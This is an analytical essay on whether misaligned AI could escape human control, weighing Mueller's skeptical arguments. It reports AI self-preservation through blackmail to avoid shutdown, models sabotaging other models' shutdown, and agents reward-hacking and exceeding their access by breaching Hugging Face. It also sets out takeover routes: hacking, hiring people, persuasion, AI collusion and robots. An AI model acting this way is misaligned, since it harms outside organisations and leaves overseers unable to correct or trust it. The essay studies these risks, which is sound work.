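Other experiments test for scheming, in which a model pursues an aim of its own while appearing to cooperate. In the most famous one, Anthropic's Claude 4 inferred from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

Critics object that researchers build these situations to produce bad behaviour, and there is evidence for this. Fortune (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team found that scheming fell to almost nothing when the prompt didn't stress how important the model's goal was. Companies almost never include that emphasis in practice. But researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz left it out of their experiments and still found models sabotaging the shutdown of other models. Mueller's explanation doesn't easily account for this, because nobody had given the models a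 pressing goal that conflicted with the shutdown.

These experiments show that models can behave in this way, but provide little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use. Mueller emphasizes this and points out that no such behavior has appeared in deployed systems. When his paper came out in December 2025, he could fairly say that the evidence for shutdown resistance and scheming came from artificial tests.

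### The summer of 2026

The most serious incident so far took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents were being tested on their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a primary cause and cites the boat race as an early example. Of the 898 tasks in the test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

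Many of the agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed. They kept going, in many cases for days, and attacked another company because they wrongly believed that the grading program would also check how they had found the answer.

LeCun said that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. That claim is hard to defend given OpenAI's extracts from the agents' reasoning. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, while others wrote that it was probably unauthorised and took part anyway.

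People were slow to notice what was happening. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents communicating in a way nobody had approved and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but the staff on call let the test continue. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had caused the breach.

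OpenAI already used software to monitor its models' written reasoning, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says the system it had by late August, after the incident, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This supports Mueller's claim that people can notice such things, but weakens the claim that they actually do.

Anthropic had a similar experience. In July it searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts, and that a fourth incident, from January, was found only in August. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet, so people were partly to blame. Anthropic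 then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, but it searched very broadly, and most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do this kind of harm. The rate was much higher in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%.

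People's record of correcting AI systems is mixed. In early July, before the breach, OpenAI's staff repaired the part of their system that the agents were misusing, but by July 8 the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again. The repair fixed a security flaw without changing the agents' tendency to look for one. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI writes that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models using misaligned strategies on hard tasks. This matters for Mueller's remark that computer scientists can reprogram a machine that goes wrong, because they first have to work out what went wrong.

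Once OpenAI understood the problem, it stopped the tests, quarantined the main model, delayed large training runs and began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. It also expanded its use of graders that look at how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, which is roughly the kind of check that training scores had lacked. In tests after the incident, the model was over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get.

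Even so, another research model later gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. A critic can point out that the company stopped expensive work over a limited breach, whereas in June it had let the tests continue. But it had to stop because the problem had come back after repairs over the summer.

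There is some evidence that the gaps are growing. OpenAI writes that reward hacks have become more complex as models have become more capable. In ten years the worst known reward hacks have gone from a boat on fire in a video game to a break-in at a real company. During one training run that contributed to the model behind the breach, the rate of complex cheating rose, and Axios reports that the models sometimes received rewards for it. One agent, whose task was to recreate a piece of software, got hold of the original, handed in a copy and earned a high reward. Here the feedback was increasing the deviation, which the comparison with laws would not lead us to expect.

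### Does it matter that these were tests?

Mueller's claim about deployed systems is still partly true. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test with reduced safeguards, and a model unavailable to customers did most of the damage. The incidents at Anthropic and the UK institute also occurred in tests without the usual safeguards. The hundredfold difference OpenAI measured suggests those safeguards are very effective.

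The claim was never true of reward hacking in general. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter its users. OpenAI partly blamed a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and withdrew the update within days. This is a very good example of Mueller's feedback, because users could see the problem and easily complain, and the company could go back to the old version.

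A model can also do harm before it is released, as Hugging Face discovered. AI companies use their newest models on their own systems before releasing them, often giving them more access than a customer would. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment is less likely to cause a catastrophe through customers' use of its models than through the company's own. If so, the absence of incidents among customers is evidence about the safer of the two settings.

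### Correction or limited ability

The same risk report rated catastrophic risk from misalignment in Anthropic's models as low. The previous one had rated it "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on ai.rud.is, which adds that Anthropic had also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its safety filters that it hadn't noticed at the time. In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the conclusion about misalignment was probably correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

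The review was fairly light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or censored the review but did neither. Anthropic's own argument also relies on the models' limited ability. Its first claim is that they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things without anyone noticing. Among other limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes and might change suddenly as models get bigger.

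The reason the risk is low matters for Mueller's argument. If people keep it low by correcting misaligned models, it could stay low as the models improve. But if it is low because the models can't do enough damage, it will rise as they improve unless correction improves too. The Hugging Face case suggests that both explanations are partly right. OpenAI stopped its agents and changed how it trains them. But its investigators could reconstruct events because the agents wrote down what they were doing in plain language, and because the agents were seeking test answers and had no plan for surviving the investigation. A more capable system with a longer-term aim might not leave such a record, and might plan for surviving an investigation.

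Mueller could reply that the correctors are getting more capable too. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that its first scan had flagged, which no human team could have read in the time. Outside pressure is also increasing. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and the Senate held a hearing on attacks by AI agents in September, where METR's president gave the evidence published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Such feedback keeps laws and contracts working roughly as intended. The weak point is that using AI to check AI works only if the checker doesn't share the fault it is looking for.

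### Many chances to intervene

Some critics think people will have so many chances to correct mistakes that it matters less how well they use each one. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this argument in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They think a rogue superintelligence could possibly cause human extinction, but only after humanity had passed a series of checkpoints. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so it would have a reason to keep people alive until machines ran everything from mining to shipping. They argue that automating all that would take a long time, so people would see the danger well before it became urgent and could reconsider at each major step. People could also refuse to build weapons of mass destruction that AI controls.

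The argument depends heavily on the number of checkpoints. If there are five, each with an independent 50% chance of stopping the threat, all five fail only about 3% of the time. But if there is also a 20% chance that people misjudge the AI so badly that they see no reason to intervene at any checkpoint, the chance of failing at all five rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 22%, and adding more checkpoints can't bring it below 20%.

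Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, divide the checkpoints into those before and those after a superintelligence arrives. They expect little from the later ones. A superintelligence could make money, manipulate people, break into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places, so it wouldn't need anyone's permission at each step. It would also foresee attempts to switch it off. They add that humanity may get only one chance to respond correctly. The comparison with laws is weakest here, because legislators can normally try again.

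Part of this reply assumes what the critics deny. Swoboda and colleagues define a superintelligence as far better than people at virtually everything, then infer that it could get past almost any obstacle. Mueller would call this inference the fallacy of omnipotence. The later checkpoints can't settle the matter on their own, because whether they would hold depends on how much power intelligence gives over the physical world.

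Swoboda and colleagues think the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system, is more promising. It works only if people recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and then cooperate in not building it. On cooperation, Swoboda and colleagues point to the 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause for six months, which no leading company did. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are better evidence for the critics, since they show that a company will sometimes stop on its own. But OpenAI stopped because of its own accidents and started again when it was satisfied. Nobody has yet seen competing companies agree to stop before an accident and stay stopped.

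Recognizing when AI has reached a checkpoint also looks difficult. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research, which is in effect a checkpoint. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive access to the company's private data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

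## Does superior intelligence give control of the physical world?

If people miss the early signs of misalignment, whether they can still stop an AI depends on what it can do to prevent them. Mueller thinks it could do very little. He calls the contrary assumption the fallacy of omnipotence, and his case against it runs roughly like this:

1. A data centre computes but does not act. To change anything in the physical world, an AI needs effectors, such as motors, weapons or hired people.
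2. To defeat humanity it would also need energy, supplies, money and control of social institutions.
3. People hold all of these, and being more intelligent than the owner of something doesn't transfer it.
4. Rival AIs would stand in its way.
5. So superior intelligence would not give a machine the power to defeat humanity.

The first premise is true, but it is also true of a general in a bunker, who moves an army by sending messages. An AI with an internet connection can send messages too. The third premise is a good corrective to stories in which a machine gains power just by being intelligent enough. Most of the smartest people alive don't run countries, and many have little influence even in their own workplaces. However, the differences in intelligence between people may be small compared with the difference between people and a superintelligence, and an AI, unlike a person, could run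 thousands of copies of itself. The premise therefore shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee power, but not that an AI couldn't acquire it.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar distinction more carefully in "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains and bodies as their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have enabled them to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among those tools.

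Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they deny that capability has to turn into power. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that a capable enough system will get power whatever anyone does, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what it can access and do. They borrow methods from other kinds of engineering, such as giving each system only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, and installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. They don't want a person to approve every action, because they expect that the person would end up approving actions without checking them or that the company would lose out to a less careful competitor.

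Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for optimism is that people will trust an AI with important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good argument against the literal-minded paperclip maximiser, but a weaker one against a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop doing so. Narayanan and Kapoor call that kind of deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", partly because people can inspect a model's internals and use other AI to catch it.

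They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI. Chess is an exception, since a player with a chess program can hardly do better than copy its moves, but they attribute this to speed, which they think is irrelevant in most areas. However, this argument assumes that the AI people are using is on their side. If it is the misaligned system, its abilities don't count towards the defence.

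The essay leaves out military AI, which it says needs a separate, deeper analysis. That is reasonable for an essay about the economy, but weapons are the most obvious way for AI to act on the physical world, so the argument can't by itself rule out the power step. Narayanan and Kapoor kept their framework in a May 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. It answers a critic who pointed to new cyber and biological dangers, and it relies on making society more resilient. Narayanan's position changed more when he later conceded that human control could break down if AI improved AI with no human involved.

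### Taking control of computers

Computers open valves, set railway signals and switch power lines, so an AI that controlled the right ones could act on the physical world without a robot. Human hackers did this in December 2015, when they got into the networks of Ukrainian electricity companies, opened circuit breakers remotely and cut off power to roughly 230,000 people for up to six hours.

The best recent evidence about AI comes from a simulated company network. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest network the institute had built, without human help. The institute had tightened the network's security and had not planted a way in. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin,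 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team matters most, because it would have had fifteen hours to notice the intruder. However, OpenAI's agents got into a real company, Hugging Face, in July.

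Tests on real products show more modest capabilities. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate on "Hard" challenges was 39%, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Still, OpenAI has given GPT-6.2 Astra its "Critical" rating for cyber capability. OpenAI writes that a model can qualify by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human intervention. Constantin reports that the institute thinks its results support the rating for both Astra models.

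So Mueller can't rely on a lack of access to computers. His better reply is that breaking a system is much easier than running it. An intruder can black out a city with a few commands, but keeping the power on for ten years against the owners' wishes takes fuel, spare transformers and repair crews. The Ukrainian engineers restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Hacking could bring an AI money, secrets and places to keep copies of itself, and could do terrible damage, but an AI that depended on the same power grid would have good reason not to wreck it.

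### Working through people

An AI with money could hire people to do physical work for it. Someone who accepts an ordinary-looking job from an online client needs no persuading and may never learn what the job is for. One contractor could rent a building, another could assemble a machine, and a third could deliver it. This would get harder as the project grew, because banks can freeze accounts and large or strange orders attract attention. Still, nearly all the effectors in the world are for hire, so Mueller's point about them is much less reassuring if an AI has money.

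An AI that could persuade people would also be able to enlist those who wouldn't help for money alone. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They thought human persuaders were already close to the limit of what anyone could achieve.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against skilled human persuaders. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, got paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points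 further than professional canvassers did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p, compared with a conversation about something else.

This doesn't refute the prediction, since giving away less than a pound barely goes against a person's self-interest, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to donation tests for that reason. But it does weaken their reason for making the prediction. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. Speed, which Narayanan and Kapoor considered irrelevant in most areas, appears to explain most of the difference. The number of factual claims predicted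 how much people were persuaded, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Critics can also cite a field experiment, Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21. Since a chatbot can't force anyone into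 an open argument, Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies.

That is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will quietly persuade an electorate, but an AI trying to get power might only need to persuade a few people in the right jobs. Some people in those jobs already ask AI models for advice. An engineer who asks a model whether a safeguard is necessary has started the open conversation herself, and she may do so every working day.

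Recruiting strangers for something plainly dangerous would be riskier for the AI. Suppose one person in a thousand would agree to help and ten in a thousand would report the request. After 1,000 approaches, the AI would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one accomplice, but it should expect ten reports. The chance of finding an accomplice before the first report is 1 in 11. An AI could improve these odds by choosing its targets well or hiding the purpose, so ordinary paid work seems the more worrying route.

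There is little sign so far of AI persuading people on a large scale. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no real-world effect to match those seen in experiments, although campaigns and intelligence agencies could use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise thinks persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. But the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a test in which a model, without authorisation, tried to persuade the human maintainer of a software project to accept malicious code.

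### Authority that people hand over

An AI would need to hack or manipulate its way in only if people were trying to keep it out. They may instead give it control of budgets, supply chains and other machines, one sensible decision at a time, because it does the work better or more cheaply. Mueller's objection is mostly about a contest between people and an AI, which would not happen if people handed over control this way.

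Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the temptation to let AI handle ever larger tasks from end to end. But they expect companies to resist it, because badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. They expect adoption in dangerous settings to take decades. As an example of what makes organisations cautious, they cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also cite the self-driving car company Cruise, which lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival Waymo.

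This works when mistakes show up quickly and hurt whoever made them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a case where neither happened. Nobody could easily trace harms to the recommendation algorithms, TikTok pressured its competitors to rely on them more, and regulators were slow to act. A misaligned AI that did its job well would be even harder to catch this way, because it might make no mistakes for a long time.

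AI companies have not taken decades to adopt AI. Claude's share of Anthropic's research jumped between March and August 2026. AI research is unusually easy to hand over to AI because it happens on computers and the researchers are enthusiastic about the technology. This research also determines what the next AI will be like, so it is odd that it has the fewest checks on adoption.

Each handover of work to AI may be reversible on its own. Reversal becomes difficult when a company has dismissed the people who knew how to do the job and its competitors have done the same. Switching off the AI is still physically possible, but it may be so disruptive that nobody does it. Whether this would be a permanent loss of control depends on whether people could eventually rebuild what they had given up.

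### Would rival AIs check one another?

The rivals in Mueller's argument would have to be nearly as capable as the AI they were opposing. Currently, no company is far ahead in hacking. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten. The AI Security Institute warns that these figures don't predict whether open models will match the most recent advances.

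A lead of a few months can matter, though. OpenAI published results for GPT-5.6 Sol in July and for GPT-6 Astra in September, and on the institute's hardest network the older model always failed while the newer one always succeeded. But such a lead is useful only if an AI can turn it into lasting power before the others catch up, and taking control of factories and armies takes longer than that.

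It is less clear what capable rivals would do. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 30% of what it wants if people stay in charge. Another AI proposes a joint takeover with a 50% chance of success, after which each would get half of what it wants. If failure would leave them with nothing, the AI can expect to achieve only 25% by joining, so it should refuse. If it then learns that its developers are about to retrain it, and its expectation from staying loyal falls to 10%, it should accept. AIs that do fairly well under human control therefore have some reason to protect it, whether or not they like people.

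A conspiracy among more AIs is more powerful but also more likely to be exposed. If ten AIs each have a 90% chance of keeping a secret, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep it is about 35%. But copies of one model may all reason alike, in which case the chance could be close to 90%. Ten competing companies whose systems have similar training might therefore provide much less protection than ten independent systems would, and a million copies of one model provide hardly any.

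AIs have cooperated in ways nobody approved. OpenAI's agents coordinated during the Hugging Face incident, and models in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiments sabotaged other models' shutdown. But some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, and neither case shows that AIs with conflicting aims would agree to share power.

Rivalry doesn't guarantee safety for people either, since two armies can harm civilians while fighting each other. People are safer if at least one side is defending them. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will often favour defenders, who can find and fix flaws in their own systems before an attacker finds them. They mention that Google had already added language models to its tools for finding security flaws in open-source software. Their argument is the most useful version of Mueller's point about rivals, but it depends on AI reliably doing what defenders ask.

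### Robots

Robots would let an AI act in the physical world without relying on people, who can resign or call the police. Robots are improving quickly from a low base. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept for a narrow task in a setting designed for orderly work.

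General-purpose language models can also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, keeping only its own notes and code, and then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

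Physical robots are harder to control. QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra Lands Another Critical Hit on Embodied Models* (2026), a Chinese report, covers tests by the robotics company XDOF, which had AI models operate two-armed robots on 16 tasks, 30 times each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

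Success rates like these are far below what a self-sufficient AI would need. A repair with 20 steps, each with a 96% chance of success, would succeed only 44% of the time. If the robot could notice each failure and retry that step once, the figure would rise to about 97%. The ability to recover from mistakes therefore matters at least as much as the success rate on the first attempt, but some mistakes, such as dropping a transformer, don't allow a second attempt.

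### What an AI would still need people for

An AI that turned against humanity today would depend on human workers for nearly everything that kept it running.

| Need | Who provides it now | What an AI would need instead |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power-station staff, fuel suppliers, line crews | Robots that can repair equipment outdoors and in bad weather |
| Working servers | Technicians who replace parts and maintain the cooling | Robots that can work throughout a data centre |
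| New chips | Miners, chemical workers, chip-factory engineers | An automated supply chain from ore to chip |
| Transport | Drivers, dockers, mechanics | Vehicles that robots can load, inspect and repair |
| Money and contracts | Banks, company directors, courts | Human front men, or no need to trade with people |

Some of these services would run out sooner than others. A data centre cut off from the grid would have backup power for perhaps a few days, but its chips could work for years. Automating the most visible part of a job also leaves many other tasks for people to do. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the sociologist Karen Levy on truck drivers, who inspect their vehicles, secure loads, make repairs and deal with customers and paperwork. She expects those tasks to be much harder to automate than motorway driving.

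The dexterity needed for such work may come sooner than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that by November the best system could do 43% of the tasks on five long-running benchmarks at least 80% of the time, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. If the pace since September holds, Playground expects the top system to finish 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. This forecast is highly uncertain because it extrapolates from a three-month spurt. Playground also notes that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

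Even if a robot can do a job in a laboratory, an AI would need millions of robots to replace human workers, along with factories to build them and other robots to maintain the factories. It therefore seems safe to say that AI will depend on human workers for the next few years, but rash to count on this for several decades. How long this lasts depends largely on how fast industry can grow.

As long as an AI depends on human workers, that dependence protects people better against extinction than against loss of control. An AI that needs power-station crews has a strong reason to keep them alive, but it need not obey them, just as a landowner can depend on farm workers without taking orders from them. The farm workers have power over the landowner only if they can stop work together. Power-station crews would likewise have to know that the AI was working against them, agree to stop serving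 it, and accept the harm that stopping would do to everyone else on the same grid.

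## Physical limits on computation, energy and building

An AI that no longer needed human workers would still have to obey the laws of physics. Mueller cites three physical limits on computers to argue that machine intelligence could not grow without bound.

Landauer's limit concerns heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of energy:

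E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most 3.5 × 10^20 erasures.

Hans-Joachim Bremermann combined Einstein's E = mc² with quantum uncertainty to derive a limit on processing speed, now called Bremermann's limit. He concluded that a kilogram of matter can process at most c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50, bits per second, where c is the speed of light and h is Planck's constant. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd notes that critics have faulted Bremermann's derivation, but he gets a similar figure, 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, from a later theorem.

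Bekenstein's bound concerns memory. A region of radius R that contains energy E can hold at most this many bits:

I = 2πRE ÷ (ħc ln 2)

The energy includes the energy equivalent of any mass, and ħ is h divided by 2π. One kilogram of matter within a radius of one metre can hold at most about 2.6 × 10^43 bits.

Engineers are unlikely to get near the last two limits. Lloyd calculates that a one-kilogram computer using all the memory physics allows would have to turn its matter into energy, and would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer could in principle avoid it by working in reversible steps that lose no information, though it would still have to erase its errors.

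### Finite but far above humanity

Physical limits rule out an infinitely powerful machine, but they would rule out one more powerful than humanity only if humanity were already somewhere near those limits.

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate is that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match it, though the plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. On that estimate, matching all 8 billion human brains would take about 8 × 10^24 operations per second. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that each operation erases about ten bits, which would allow roughly 3 × 10^19 operations per joule at Landauer's limit. A computer at that limit would need about 270 kilowatts, roughly the power of a hundred electric kettles, to match every human brain.

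| | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| Today's chips (Forethought) | about 10^13 |
| Human brain (Carlsmith's central estimate, 20 watts) | about 5 × 10^13 |
| Landauer's limit, ten erasures per operation | about 3 × 10^19 |

Mueller's three limits are a good argument against the idea of an all-powerful machine. But a machine could stay well within those limits and still be powerful enough to defeat humanity.

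### An energy equation for superintelligence

A more practical argument starts from the machines people can actually build. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, accept that superintelligence is possible in principle, but argue that on present semiconductor technology it would need far more power than civilisation has. They estimate the power like this:

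E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s

- E(brain) is the power a human brain uses, which they put at 12 watts.
- f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same work.
- G is the number of people the machine has to outthink.
- s is how far it has to exceed them. They use 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

The result depends almost entirely on f, which the paper derives from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in fine biological detail. Simulating 10 million neurons drew 270 kilowatts, and one second of brain activity took more than eight hours. Scaled up to the 100 billion neurons of a human brain, the simulation would draw 2.7 gigawatts and still run about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. Correcting for the speed gives the paper's f of 2.7 × 10^13.

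With G = 1, the machine needs 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the United States' generating capacity. With G = 8 billion, it needs 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output.

Stiefel and Coggan's results are about four times too high because 2.7 gigawatts divided by 12 watts is 225 million, not the 900 million they state. That error hardly matters on this scale. A much bigger problem is their assumption that a machine as intelligent as a person must do as much computing as a detailed simulation of a person's brain. A supercomputer simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator would use vastly more energy than the calculator, but adding two numbers doesn't require such a simulation.

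Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They reply that an equally intelligent device must carry out an equally complex computation, whatever it is made of, and that highly simplified model neurons "will certainly not suffice". They allow that leaving out the biological detail might save a factor of 1,000, but say this would reduce the problem without solving it. For a machine that only has to exceed one person, that saving would nearly solve it. It would cut the requirement from 9.7 × 10^14 watts to 0.97 terawatts, or about 0.24 terawatts with the arithmetic corrected, which is less than the 1.2 terawatts the United States can generate. Their own figures therefore contradict their claim that any reasonable assumptions put the requirement orders of magnitude above that of a large industrial nation.

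### Sandberg's objections

In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Anders Sandberg, who has studied emulating brains on computers, had already answered an earlier argument of this kind by the physicist Lawrence Krauss. Krauss had estimated that a computer as capable as a human mind would need over 10 terawatts, while the brain uses about 10 watts. Closing that gap would take 40 doublings of efficiency, or about 120 years at three years per doubling.

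Sandberg objects that you can get "any answer you want" by assuming a number of operations for the brain and calculating the energy from that. Krauss's figure implies about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, while the median of one collection of estimates was 10^18. The result depends just as much on how detailed the neuron model is. The standard detailed model takes about 1,200 operations to simulate a millisecond, but a simpler one takes 13 and may behave well enough.

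He also denies that a machine has to do a task the way the brain does. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer almost no time, because the computer works on the list directly. Special-purpose chips can save another factor of ten or a hundred.

Krauss was closer to the truth about how quickly the energy efficiency of chips doubles. Sandberg corrected his doubling time to 1.57 years, but *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that efficiency has doubled only every 2.7 years since 2000. At that rate, if AI needed a trillionfold improvement in efficiency, it would be about a century away. Sandberg argues that nobody has shown it needs anything like that. His argument doesn't show that superintelligence would need little energy either, and he accepts that the actual requirement will be unknown until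 people understand intelligence.

### What the systems of 2026 use

Today's AI models are built from the highly simplified artificial neurons that Stiefel and Coggan thought inadequate. Yet Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games, taking fewer actions than the median human tester on most levels.

The price of running an AI model gives a rough upper limit on the power it uses. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network. If all $168 had gone on electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, it would have bought 1,680 kilowatt-hours, an average of about 110 kilowatts over the 15.4 hours. The actual average must be lower unless OpenAI charges less than it pays for electricity. Stiefel and Coggan's simulation would need about 80 terawatts to run one human brain at normal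 speed, roughly 700 million times the 110 kilowatts.

Training takes far more energy than running a finished model. In March 2025 Forethought extrapolated that a future "GPT-6" would need 10^29 operations, about 100,000 times as many as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. At 10^13 operations per joule, that would take about 1.2 gigawatts for 100 days. Real training runs don't use all of their chips' capacity, so the power would be higher. But one large power station, or a few, could supply it, and a company can run many copies of a model after training it once.

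The equation is still useful with other inputs. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, describes a current eight-chip server that performs 3 × 10^16 operations per second on about 12 kilowatts. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, the server matches 30 brains and uses 400 watts for each brain it matches.

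| Assumption about computing | To exceed one person threefold | To exceed a million people | To exceed 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiefel and Coggan, as published | 9.7 × 10^14 W | 9.7 × 10^20 W | 7.8 × 10^24 W |
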